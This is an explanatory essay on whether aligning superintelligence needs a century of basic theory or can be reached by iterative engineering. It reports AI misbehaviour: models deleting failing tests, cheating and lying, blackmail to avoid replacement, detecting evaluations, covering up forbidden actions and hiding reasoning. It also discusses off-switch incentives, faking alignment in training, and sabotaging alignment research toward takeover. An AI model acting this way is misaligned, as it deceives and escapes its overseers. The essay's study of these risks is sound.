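# Does AI alignment need a century of basic research on minds and optimisation, and what could shorten it?

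## What is being claimed when people say alignment needs a century of research?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend, including in situations they cannot test. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to shorten its waiting list. The system could schedule operations better, or it could remove every patient who fails to answer a letter. The hospital wants better scheduling, and training can push the system towards that while a clerk checks each deletion. It is harder to make sure the system still behaves this way when nobody is checking.

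Researchers worry about alignment most in the case of superintelligence, meaning an AI system much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People could check little of what such a system did and might be unable to stop it if it had the wrong aims. Some researchers hold that nobody can reliably align a superintelligence without a theory of minds and optimisation that may take generations to build, and "a hundred years" has become a common shorthand for that time. Others expect ordinary engineering to be enough. The two camps disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use "a century" and "possible" in several senses.

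Optimisation is any process that steers the world, or a design, towards outcomes that rank high by some measure. Machine learning relies on it. Cold Takes' *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* describes the general method as a search through candidate models for one that does well on a set of examples. A simple case is fitting a straight line to pairs of numbers, such as temperatures and ice cream sales. The computer adjusts the line's slope and height to minimise the gap between the line and the data. Training a chatbot uses the same method but adjusts billions of numbers instead of two. The finished system may then optimise too, as a chess program does when it searches for winning moves, and what it optimises for may differ from what its makers were measuring.

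A theory of minds would be a general account of how goal-directed systems represent the world, form goals and change as they grow more capable. (In psychology, "theory of mind" means a person's ability to guess what other people think.) Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical research aimed at such a theory. One of its questions is how to make a system corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction from its makers. If a system picks whichever action has the highest expected score, and finishing its task scores 10 while being switched off scores 0, it does better by disabling the switch. If being switched off scores 12, it does better by provoking its makers into switching it off. At 10 the system is indifferent, but then it has no reason to keep the switch working, and the score needed for indifference shifts as its chance of finishing changes. Researchers want a general design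 that avoids these problems however capable the agent is, but no proposal has been generally accepted.

The field's methods puzzle outsiders. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) describes days of reading mathematics, pacing about and trying to prove theorems, with no experiments. He studies agents, which are a real phenomenon, but he expects the laws governing them not to depend on what they are made of, and he thinks AI models do not yet show the behaviour he wants to understand. He compares this work to that of Alan Turing, who worked out in a 1936 paper what computing machines could do in general, without needing experiments. Altair also concedes that researchers in the field do not yet know which mathematical objects are the right ones. In a long reply beneath the essay, a commenter objects that a theory of agency could be tested on humans and current AI models, and that computation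 may be unusual among everyday notions in how neatly mathematics captures it.

Iterative alignment does not rely on the general theory. Developers train a real system, test it, correct the problems they find and test again. For example, a commenter on *The Problem*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, complains that Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was deleting software tests that its code failed instead of fixing the code. A developer who sees this can penalise the deletions in training, then set new programming tasks and count how often the model still deletes failed tests.

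### The textbook from the future

The figure of a hundred years comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and the best-known pessimist about alignment. In September 2021, in a written online debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he imagined a "Textbook From 100 Years In The Future" containing simple, robust solutions to everything. The version people usually repeat is from his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", where he wrote that if we had such a textbook, with all the simple ideas that actually work in practice, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

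He gave an example from neural networks. Each artificial neuron passes its input through a small function, and for decades most networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Training sends a correction signal backwards through the layers, and each layer multiplies the signal by the slope of that function. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4. After ten layers, ignoring the network's other multipliers, at most $(1/4)^{10}$ of the signal remains, about one part in a million, so the early layers hardly learn. Its replacement, ReLU, is $\max(x, 0)$, which has a slope of 1 for any positive input and so doesn't shrink the signal. The field took decades to discover this change, confirm that it worked and adopt it, although a student can learn it in a minute.

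The remark splits the job into finding the solution and building it. On this view, building takes six months and finding takes nearly all of the century, partly because it includes telling the right ideas apart from clever-sounding ones that work on weak systems and fail on strong ones. The solution might fill only a thin book and still be generations away. But this is a guess about a book nobody has seen. ReLU is a single example, picked because it turned out simple, and plenty of hard-won knowledge, such as how to make advanced computer chips, has stayed complicated after people acquired it.

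Yudkowsky's hundred-year figure also came with a condition that people often leave out. He wrote that human science could solve all this given a century *and unlimited retries*. He thinks the problem is deadly because of the first critical try, meaning the first use of a system so capable that nobody could undo a failure of alignment. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, discuss this in *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). They write that humanity probably wouldn't have much trouble with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but would very likely settle on a wrong answer if it had three hundred years to develop theory and no chance to watch a few AI systems become radically smarter. So Yudkowsky does not claim that a century of basic research would be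 enough. He does not treat the number as a measurement either. In TIME in March 2023, he wrote only that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half of the sixty-odd years that AI itself had taken, which is a minimum of about thirty years.

How long the work takes also depends on what counts as finishing it. In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky sets a very low standard. He would accept an AI system that carried out one decisive task with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets a higher one in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, where a solution means building superintelligent agents, staying safe, and being able to draw out their main benefits. He adds that humanity could avoid failure without solving the problem in this sense, for instance by getting the benefits some other way and never building such agents. Someone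 using Carlsmith's full definition can reasonably give a longer estimate than someone using Yudkowsky's minimum.

### Four meanings of "a century"

Taken at face value, a century is a forecast in calendar years at today's pace. It assumes that the number of researchers, their tools and their habits stay roughly the same, though people who make the forecast do not always say so. In early 2025, in a forum discussion of Landau-Taylor's *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, one commenter wrote that he had grown pessimistic about solving the open technical problems "even given 100 years of work on them". Another replied that the field did look on track for a hundred years, provided the world's technology stayed frozen. That condition rules out better AI assistants for the researchers, and it also removes the deadline.

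A century can also stand for an amount of labour, measured in person-years (one person working full time for one year). *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) measures the problem by effort when it discusses whether alignment is a job the size of the Apollo programme, which cost roughly $200 billion in current money. The answer would give a government a budget but not, by itself, a completion date. Taken literally, a hundred person-years is not much, since a hundred people could do that work in one year. Anyone who uses "a century" to mean an amount of effort is assuming some number of workers, usually without stating it.

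The claim can also mean that alignment needs a century of serial work, in which each step depends on the result of the one before. For example, researchers cannot prove theorems about a concept until someone has defined it. Many people can divide parallel work among themselves, but extra people cannot shorten serial work below a minimum time. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), Yudkowsky said that even if an unforeseen breakthrough made alignment feasible, the remaining work would still have "some minimum time-expense". A century of serial work is a much stronger claim than a century at today's pace, because hiring more researchers would not shorten it.

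These three meanings fit into one line of arithmetic. Let $W$ be the total work in person-years, $N$ the number of researchers able to do it, and $S$ the length in years of the longest chain of dependent steps. The time needed, $T$, then satisfies

$$T \ge \max(W/N,\ S).$$

Finally, "a century" often means "far longer than we have". Someone who expects superintelligence in three years has little reason to care whether the theory needs thirty years or a hundred and thirty. "AGI Ruin" leans toward this meaning, since its stated subject is what humanity is not on course to solve in time. Better estimates of how long the research will take would hardly affect this claim unless they were shorter than the time left.

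Two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether alignment needs a century, because they are measuring different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both believe the work comes to 3,000 person-years, that thirty people alive can do it, and that the longest chain of sequential steps would take 25 years. One says alignment needs a century, because thirty people would take 100 years to do the work. The other says this is false, because 120 researchers would finish in 25 years. The first is estimating the time needed at today's staffing, and the second is estimating the shortest time possible at any staffing. A third person who accepts the same numbers but expects superintelligence in five years might use "a century" for either estimate, because both are too long.

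### Two meanings of "possible"

The claim that nobody can align a superintelligence without a theory is also ambiguous. It may mean that any attempt would fail, or that an attempt might succeed but nobody could know beforehand that it would. Similarly, someone who walks across a frozen lake without measuring the ice may well reach the other side, but they can't know in advance that the ice will hold.

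Someone can think alignment might succeed and still deny that anyone can yet count on it. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of a new research organisation called Resolution, takes this view in an interview summarised by Reed (2026). He thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. He says the AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence that they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman.

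Several of the strongest-sounding claims for theory are, on a close reading, claims about knowledge. *Please wonder about the hard parts of the alignment problem* holds that without solving agent foundations, or otherwise understanding minds well enough, nobody can have "good reasons" for expecting a system to have the right goals. The system could still have them by luck. Yudkowsky has made claims both about knowledge and about whether alignment can succeed. In "AGI Ruin" he asks for justifiable cause to believe that an AI system will not kill everyone, which concerns what its builders know. In the 2021 discussion he said that we were waiting on a miracle for alignment "to be possible at all", which concerns whether any attempt could work. Evidence about one of these claims may not bear on the other. If a company built a superintelligence next year with present methods and all went well,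 that would refute the claim that every attempt must fail, but the company might still have had no good grounds for trying.

### Who holds what

Soares is among those who think theory is necessary. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he calls humanity's prospects quite dim without a "science of artificial minds". MIRI's policy in *The Problem* is that nobody should build superintelligence at least until scientists agree that it can be done safely. The commenter who doubted that even a hundred years would be enough now puts more weight on making humans more intelligent, so that more capable researchers can take over the problem.

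Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is somewhere in between. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he judges that the first stage of training alone is increasingly unlikely to produce a scheming system, which is one feared route to disaster, but he doesn't think the whole problem is solved. Ngo argued in the 2021 debate that past a certain point AI systems will do most of the work on alignment, an approach now called automated alignment research. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that AI systems might seize control but rejects Yudkowsky's near-certainty that they would. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso is at the optimistic end. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that he quit his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough.

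## What could a theory of minds supply that testing cannot?

The argument that a theory is necessary has four premises: a superintelligence will meet situations unlike any in which people tested it; nobody can repeat the first critical try; only understanding why a system behaves well gives anyone grounds to trust it outside the tested situations; and nobody has that understanding yet. If all four are true, a superintelligence might still behave well in new situations, but whoever switches it on has no grounds to trust that it will, however many tests it has passed.

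Soares illustrates the gap between tests and reality in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* with a country that is considering making Bob its dictator and first makes him mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, and he has never been able to order the army to intimidate parliament. An AI system that cannot yet overpower its makers is in Bob's position. Testers can't safely give it a real chance to take over, and a fake chance would work only if the system did not detect that it was fake. In *Returning to ARC*, the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the mathematics of alignment, writes that AI systems already detect when people are evaluating them. Countries can hand power to presidents without a theory of cognition because voters have some reason to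 think a president's mind works much like their own, and courts and elections limit the damage if they are wrong.

Engineers usually handle new situations by trial and error. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, investigators traced the crashes to metal fatigue and manufacturers changed their designs. If a superintelligence takes over, there may be nobody left to investigate. Soares thinks a good enough theory of cognition might help, because researchers could use it to predict what state an AI would enter if it believed it could take over, and then produce that state in the laboratory.

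The test would then be only as good as the theory. Soares points out that Newton's mechanics made superb predictions but would still misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. The only signs of this flaw were small anomalies, such as a drift in Mercury's orbit. So a theory doesn't remove the problem of the first critical try. The theory helps if people have checked it more severely, and in more varied cases, than they could check the one system they are about to switch on.

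Few people dispute that researchers don't understand how trained networks work. Soares says that with this understanding, they could write by hand small programs that do parts of what trained networks do, and could find strange failures in advance instead of by trial and error. *Returning to ARC*, by ARC's director, gives a simpler example. Anyone can test the AI model GPT-5.6 on random mathematics problems and count how many it gets right, but nobody can predict that number by analysing how the model works, so nobody knows what change in its inputs would make the model stop working.

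The main dispute is over whether trusting an AI requires understanding it. The same director puts the chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman at only 20–30%. Someone who accepts that estimate can see theory as insurance without thinking every other approach is hopeless. A strict defender of the view that theory is necessary would reply that nobody has evidence from superhuman systems to support such an estimate.

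### Copernicus and Galileo

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that three hundred years of theory without retries would probably end in a wrong answer, and they give an example from astronomy. By 500 CE, they write, the world had agreed that the Sun went around the Earth. Astronomers largely rejected Copernicus's rival theory, and opinion shifted only after Galileo built a telescope and saw moons circling Jupiter.

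The false consensus did last more than a thousand years, even though Aristarchus had proposed a Sun-centred system in the third century BC, but the rest of the story is too simple. Jupiter's moons, which Galileo found in 1610, proved only that some bodies do not circle the Earth. An astronomer could accept them and still follow Tycho Brahe, in whose system the planets circled the Sun while the Sun circled the Earth. Much of the case for a Sun-centred system came from Johannes Kepler, who used Brahe's naked-eye measurements to show that planets move in ellipses, and from Newton, who explained the ellipses with a single law of gravity. Astronomers did not find direct evidence that the Earth moves until the 1720s, when most of them already believed it.

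So I would count the example as support for part of the claim: people needed new evidence to escape a wrong theory.

None of that evidence came from a catastrophe, though, and people collected all of it from Earth. The finished theory also worked in places where nobody had tested it. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune within about a degree of the position calculated from Newton's laws.

A lot depends on whether weak AI systems can supply the kind of evidence that telescopes supplied for astronomy. Yudkowsky and Soares think the vital evidence is what happens when an AI becomes radically smarter, which nobody can watch safely. ARC's director sees more continuity, writing in *Returning to ARC* that nothing conceptually surprising has to change between a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to get reward and a model that would try to take over the US government.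 If so, researchers can already study a weak form of the failure they fear, although the director wouldn't bet on them learning how to fix it this way.

The three-hundred-year claim is also a problem for anyone who hopes to finish the theory before building AI. Soares accepts this and recommends other routes to a good future, such as uploading (copying human minds into computers).

### What a clean test record proves

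Statistics gives an exact version of the worry about tests. Suppose a system fails in a fraction $p$ of situations, and testers draw $n$ situations at random from the mix it will meet in use. The chance that they see no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean record is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

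After 300 clean tests, then, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the system fails less than 1% of the time.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this kind of reasoning to tests in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. AdvBench, a public set of 520 such prompts, is big enough to be informative about common harms, because a run with no harmful responses puts the rate below about 0.6%. It is much less informative about rare ones. Suppose one model does harm once in 1,000 prompts and another once in 2,000. A clean run of 520 prompts lowers the odds that you have the worse model by less than a quarter. If the worse model did harm less than about 1.4 times in 100,000 prompts, and the other half as often, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve those odds.

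Whether this matters depends on how much harm a failure does. A system that has passed a million tests without failing could still fail three times in a million, which at a billion requests a day is 3,000 failures a day. People can live with that many badly drafted emails, but they might not survive one successful takeover. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion clean runs. Aviation engineers ran into the same difficulty decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average to see a single failure.

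All these figures assume that the tests come from the same mix of situations as real use. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If the model passed a billion tests before then, testers could correctly conclude that its failure rate in the situations they sampled was below three in a billion, but the rate could jump to 100% on 1 January 2032.

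Better statistics can deal with some of this. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the chance that the next run will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen before. Developers can check the bound after every test and stop when it is low enough, and the guarantee still holds. The method also works when the mix of situations in testing differs from the mix in real use, provided developers know how the two differ. Nobody could specify that difference for a superintelligence, because it would create many of the situations it faced.

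Testers can also do much better than random prompts. Kaur considers a procedure that would draw out harm from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. One clean result from it provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm. So the $3/n$ limit applies only to undirected testing. But testers have to know that the procedure would catch a dangerous model 90% of the time. Developers can measure this on systems they have deliberately made dangerous, but they would need some reason to think the measurement also applies to a superintelligence that hides its aims.

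### What knowing the structure adds

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* has a worked example of how understanding can do what tests can't. Imagine a program that labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless. By inspecting the program, researchers learn that it applies the label "catastrophic" only when three separate things are true of the output. By inspecting the model, they learn that the three are independent, and each happens once in a million times. The chance of a catastrophe is then

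$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Estimating this probability by random sampling would take about $10^{18}$ trials, or about 32,000 years at a million trials a second. Researchers who know the structure can estimate the probabilities of the three events separately, with roughly a million samples each, and multiply them. That takes about three million samples, or three seconds at the same rate.

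The estimate holds only if the three events are independent. Suppose they all happen whenever the model concludes that nobody is watching, which it does on one in a million inputs. Each event measured alone would still occur once in a million times, but the true chance of catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Butler and Finelli found this weakness in a popular plan for flight software, in which several teams would write the same program separately in the hope that the versions would not fail together. They concluded that no experiment can justify that hope at the failure rates aviation needs. Knowledge of how the events are related has to come from something other than testing, and ARC's example takes it as given.

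ARC is trying to get such knowledge for real networks. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any network design there is a method of estimating the network's average output that is at least as accurate as random sampling given the same computing time. The method takes as input the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and a short explanation of their structure. Given the time it would take to run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times, the method's average squared error should be at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output, which is what random sampling achieves.

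The method also has to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it can't extrapolate from the inputs already tried to untried ones. Say a network takes strings of $n$ bits, a rough analysis predicts an average output of 0, and a hundred trial inputs all give 1. Random sampling would put the average at 1. Until someone supplied a reason why the output is always 1, a mechanistic method would give $100/2^n$, correcting the prediction only for the hundred inputs checked. This caution might protect people from a model that behaves well only on the inputs they try. ARC hopes that a method that matches sampling everywhere will do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit.

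The explanation could be as large and unreadable as the network, since only an algorithm has to use it. Someone can therefore agree that trust requires understanding but deny that it requires a general theory of minds, because an automatic explanation of one particular network might be enough.

The results so far are a long way from that. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that beats plain random sampling on a simple type of untrained network with random weights. In the discussion under *ARC progress update matching sampling*, a reader objects that plain sampling is a weak baseline, since cleverer sampling methods exploit structure too. The author replies that a mechanistic method could exploit the same structure, so on either view the gain comes from knowing the structure.

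*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), openly describes the gaps in the group's work. ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic" and does not fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it in an estimate. It has spent very little time on realistic inputs, such as what people type into a chatbot, and has recently spent very little on what an AI should be aligned to. ARC's director gives the group about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete.

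### What the theory would have to contain

ARC's example starts with a program that can already recognise a catastrophe. A theory of minds would have to explain what makes a system aim for or avoid a catastrophe, and what keeps it doing so as the system changes. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* divides the work into designing highly reliable agents, making agents that tolerate errors, and specifying values. Four problems come up repeatedly.

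**What a goal is inside a learned system.** Natural selection favoured people who had surviving children, but people ended up wanting tasty food, such as ice cream, which they want frozen and not melted. Soares expects training to produce goals related to the training signal in similarly odd ways. Suppose developers train a network to answer truthfully. It might aim at the truth, or it might aim at the truth only while it believes it is in training. Its answers in every training session would be the same either way, so how could developers tell from its weights which aim it has?

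**Whether goals survive self-modification.** A system that rewrites itself, or builds a successor, has to judge a mind whose choices it cannot fully predict. Soares and Fallenstein call this Vingean reflection. In one version, from formal logic, a system acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor in general, it has to show that whatever the successor proves is true. But a theorem published by Martin Löb in 1955 implies that a consistent system of ordinary mathematical strength cannot prove this about its own proofs. It could approve a successor that reasons with weaker axioms, but a system that is meant to improve needs good grounds for trusting a successor that reasons at least as well as it does. Neural networks don't act on formal proofs, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but a less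 precise version of the same problem would arise for them.

**How goals carry over when concepts change.** Doctors used to identify death with a stopped heart. Ventilators and heart transplants meant that either could happen without the other, and from the late 1960s doctors began to define death by the loss of brain function. An AI system built in 1950 to prevent deaths would have had to revise its goal too, and other revisions would have fitted the old definition equally well. What rule would pick the revision its makers would endorse, if the makers don't have the new concepts themselves?

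A theory of minds could explain how to build a system that accepts correction. The simplest case is the off-switch problem, which is how to make a system willing to let people turn it off. A full solution would also have to make the system pass this willingness on to anything it builds, and stop it from winning approval by manipulating the people who correct it. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center treats it as an unsolved technical problem how to get a system to make the world good, rather than make the user think it is good. Feedback from a person may reward both if the system can influence what that person believes.

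Nobody has shown that answers to these four questions would be enough, or that every system needs all four. A system that never rewrites itself or builds successors might not need the second. The list reflects the worries of the people who drew it up, and a developer who wants only a limited tool could reasonably ask for a shorter list.

### Can such a theory ever be complete?

Some critics think it is a mistake to try to finish the theory. The essay *alignment is infinite* describes the large problem as making things go well while minds keep getting better at thinking, for ever. New ways of thinking will keep appearing, and people can rarely understand one before it is in use. It is hard to imagine someone in 1900 foreseeing the internet and working out how to manage it. Mathematicians used the axiomatic method for two thousand years before Kurt Gödel discovered some of the most important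 facts about it. On this view, no fixed set of rules could cope with everything to come, and a textbook from the future that solves alignment is a confused idea, because its readers would have to keep writing further textbooks.

*Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* reaches a similar conclusion from everyday cases. Nobody solves parenting, marriage or international relations. The people and countries involved keep changing, so they have to maintain good relations continually. According to the essay, the same will probably be true of humans and AI. One commenter replies that a system generally competent at this maintenance would count as a solution.

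The objection is strong against anyone who promises a theory that settles alignment for good. It is much weaker against the necessity argument, which concerns the first critical try. *alignment is infinite* grants that smaller problems are finite, including ending the present period of danger from AI and making, at any given time, some system that is smarter than humanity and fine to create. However, its preferred solutions, banning artificial general intelligence and making humans smarter, are unusual. It also grants that broadly useful methods are worth developing, as they are in mathematics, even though nobody expects mathematicians to run out of problems.

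An incomplete theory can still reduce the risk. *How theory can help AI safety* gives examples from other fields. Chaos theory gives forecasters a strong reason not to attempt a detailed forecast a month ahead, even though it doesn't predict the weather itself. Programmers avoid classes of slow algorithms without calculating exact running times. Similarly, a theorem about AI could show that a certain way of training almost never produces a system that accepts correction, and developers could drop it before anyone built a dangerous version. Soares makes a related point with Newton's mechanics, which is accurate enough to put a satellite into orbit, though it is wrong near the speed of light. He takes this as a reason to give the first powerful AI as limited a task as possible.

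For ordinary software, the benefit of partial knowledge is easy to calculate. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* considers a program that engineers have proved correct in all but some cases. If those cases make up a fraction $w$ of all runs, and the program fails in a fraction $p_R$ of them, the overall failure rate is $w \times p_R$. To show that the overall rate is below one in a billion, testers need about $3w \times 10^9$ failure-free tests drawn from those cases. If the proof covers all but a thousandth of runs, the number of tests needed falls from three billion to three million.

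This calculation assumes that the program meets the unproved cases by chance. A superintelligence with the wrong aims might look for them, and then cases that make up a thousandth of situations could come up far more than a thousandth of the time. Partial theory therefore helps most when it rules out systems that would search for the gaps, and that again requires knowing what a goal is inside a learned system.

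## Can alignment be reached by engineering without such a theory?

Nobody can yet say what a goal is inside a learned system, but Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, thinks people may not have to work it out themselves. In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable", he proposes an easier target than superintelligence, which is a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. That model would then work out how to align its more capable successors.

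Leike thinks a human-level system that does alignment research is easier to align than a superintelligence, because alignment researchers can check work in their own field. He also argues that if humans can work out how to align a superintelligence, a system with the same abilities can too.

Leike was less hopeful in early 2025. AI companies were relying heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Researchers had long feared that this would produce deceptive systems, and some results looked like the start of it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 set records for deception. Leike wrote a worried memo to his colleagues, which he now says didn't age well.

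His best measure is automated auditing. One AI system, the auditor, receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a model that faces shutdown unless it harms someone. The auditor tries to provoke the model under test into misbehaving, and another AI system grades the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did much better than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 did better again in November. The remedies were simple. A modest amount of new training data reduced "agentic misalignment" to roughly zero. This is when a model acts against the people it works for, for example by blackmailing them to avoid being replaced.

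There is decent evidence that Opus 4.5 did not get its good scores merely by recognising tests. Leike's team found a set of training data that was making the model more likely to notice them, and removed it. If the good scores had depended on noticing, they should have got worse, but the finished model noticed tests less and misbehaved less. This evidence covers only one model, and it can't rule out forms of test recognition that the team didn't know how to measure.

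Leike admits that all this is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read what models produce, which they rely on to write training data, review transcripts and judge progress. Once models act in ways that people can't follow, he expects the work to feel like raising a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks that have no clear right answer, a category that includes alignment research, and made little progress. He hopes to get round this by automating the parts of alignment research that people can measure, as Anthropic has since tried with training against deception, and by letting models test many ideas and replicate the promising ones.

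A reader's comment on the essay raises a problem that this may not solve. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of a field's research, they may all make the same mistake, with no independent group to notice. Research also involves small judgements throughout, such as which results to plot and which patterns to mention, and checking them all would take people too much time.

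Someone could accept Leike's whole plan and still believe that alignment needs a theory of minds, which the AI systems doing the research would then have to build. If that would take human researchers a century, a system exactly as able as one of them would take a century too, unless people ran many copies of it or ran it much faster. So the plan is an argument about who does the research and how quickly, and it shows only that people can do without a theory until they hand the research over to AI.

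### Many failures, none of them fatal

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an optimist who quit his AI safety job, doubts that alignment will have to succeed on a first critical try. "We can fail at it many times and still be OK," he writes in a passage that Transformer quotes. His reasons are that frontier models cost too much for anyone to leap far ahead, that they improve fairly slowly during training, and that progress from one model to the next has been very smooth. Developers learned what to avoid when the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", just as engineers build the next bridge differently after one falls.

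He also thinks that AI models start out close to good behaviour, because they learn from vast amounts of human writing before anyone trains them to do tasks. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he argues that well-known cases of bad behaviour are milder than they look. In an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, a model acting as a stock trader received an illegal tip and, under pressure from its managers, bought the shares. Garriga-Alonso thinks the model guessed that its managers wanted this. The rate of such behaviour fell to nearly zero when the instructions clearly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they clearly encouraged it.

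In another of his examples, Cundy and Gleave trained probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, to recognise lies. They then trained the model to avoid setting off the probes, and its rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. This training could have taught the model to lie in ways the probes miss, but the probes kept working throughout, even though nobody updated them.

A natural objection is that current models behave well because they are too weak to gain much by behaving badly. Garriga-Alonso replies that they are also too weak to hide their thoughts. Models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers who read it have never found one scheming to take over the world. Garriga-Alonso doubts that a model would suddenly start having such thoughts.

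This reply is weaker now than when he wrote it. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These incidents are far less serious than taking over the world, but they are harder to explain as a polite guess at what the managers wanted.

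For future models, Garriga-Alonso relies on something like mathematical induction. An aligned model helps people to align the next one, which is only slightly more capable, and so on upwards. How well this works depends a great deal on how many failures people catch. Suppose each new model has a chance $f$ of coming out with the wrong aims, and people catch and fix a fraction $c$ of these failures before the model helps to train its successor. The chance of getting through $k$ generations without an uncaught failure is

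$$\bigl(1 - f(1-c)\bigr)^k.$$

If each of ten generations has a 10% chance of failure (both numbers are invented), people who catch 95% of failures have about a 95% chance of missing none. If they catch only half, the chance is about 60%. This calculation assumes that failures are independent and that one uncaught failure ruins every later generation. Garriga-Alonso would dispute the second assumption, since he expects people to catch in a later model what they missed in an earlier one.

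This optimism has spread. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer. For the new estimate, he assumed no further progress on alignment.

### What current models have not tested

Evan Hubinger, who works with Leike at Anthropic, agrees that current models are mostly well aligned. He writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that, if he had to choose, he would probably pick the values of Claude 3 Opus over those of an average human, each after ideal reflection. But he worries that nobody has yet encountered the difficulties that made people expect alignment to be hard.

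He uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to P versus NP, a problem in theoretical computer science, and beyond. If developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, he thinks alignment is a steam-engine problem and they will solve it. He still thinks it could be an Apollo problem, because almost all the evidence so far comes from faults that are easy to detect.

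Human oversight gives developers a correct answer to train on when a person can read a transcript and see that a model cheated, but not when the work is too complex to follow or the flaw too subtle to notice. Hubinger wrote in late 2025 that people could still understand what models did by reviewing it directly, although help from other models was useful for long transcripts. Success with those models is therefore weak evidence that oversight will work once people can no longer understand what models do.

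He makes a similar point about the bad personas that models pick up in training. Developers have found several, all of them easy to detect because the models wrote down their bad intentions or treated made-up scenarios as real. A more capable model may hide a bad persona better, and it may also adopt a different kind. A weak model can only imitate a superintelligence poorly, so training favours personas from human fiction, such as robots that blackmail people. A strong model can act out its best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave, and training may then favour that persona instead.

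Hubinger worries most about training on tasks that take a long time. Suppose a company trains an AI to run a business and rewards it for profits over several years. The AI will do better if it acquires resources, gains influence and keeps itself running. Enough of this training could produce an agent with long-term goals of its own. Such an agent would have a reason to behave well in training, to keep those goals from being changed. Training could then no longer correct it, because it would earn the same rewards whatever it wanted. In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this route at 20–25%, against 10–15% for bad personas. In late 2025 he thought developers had barely begun the kind of training that would test it.

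Garriga-Alonso answers that this may be true of most conceivable agents, but developers don't pick agents at random. They start from a model with human-like habits of thought, teach it early on to accept correction, and inspect it with probes and other models as they go. Hubinger accepts that this might work, but disagrees more sharply about the first critical try. He thinks the failure could come from a model that had the wrong aims but looked like one more small step. It could quietly sabotage alignment research, for instance by reversing the results of a few experiments, and make sure its successor shared its aims rather than its makers'. He doesn't expect one new model to be able to seize the world, and he doesn't think it would need to, because it could leave the takeover to later models.

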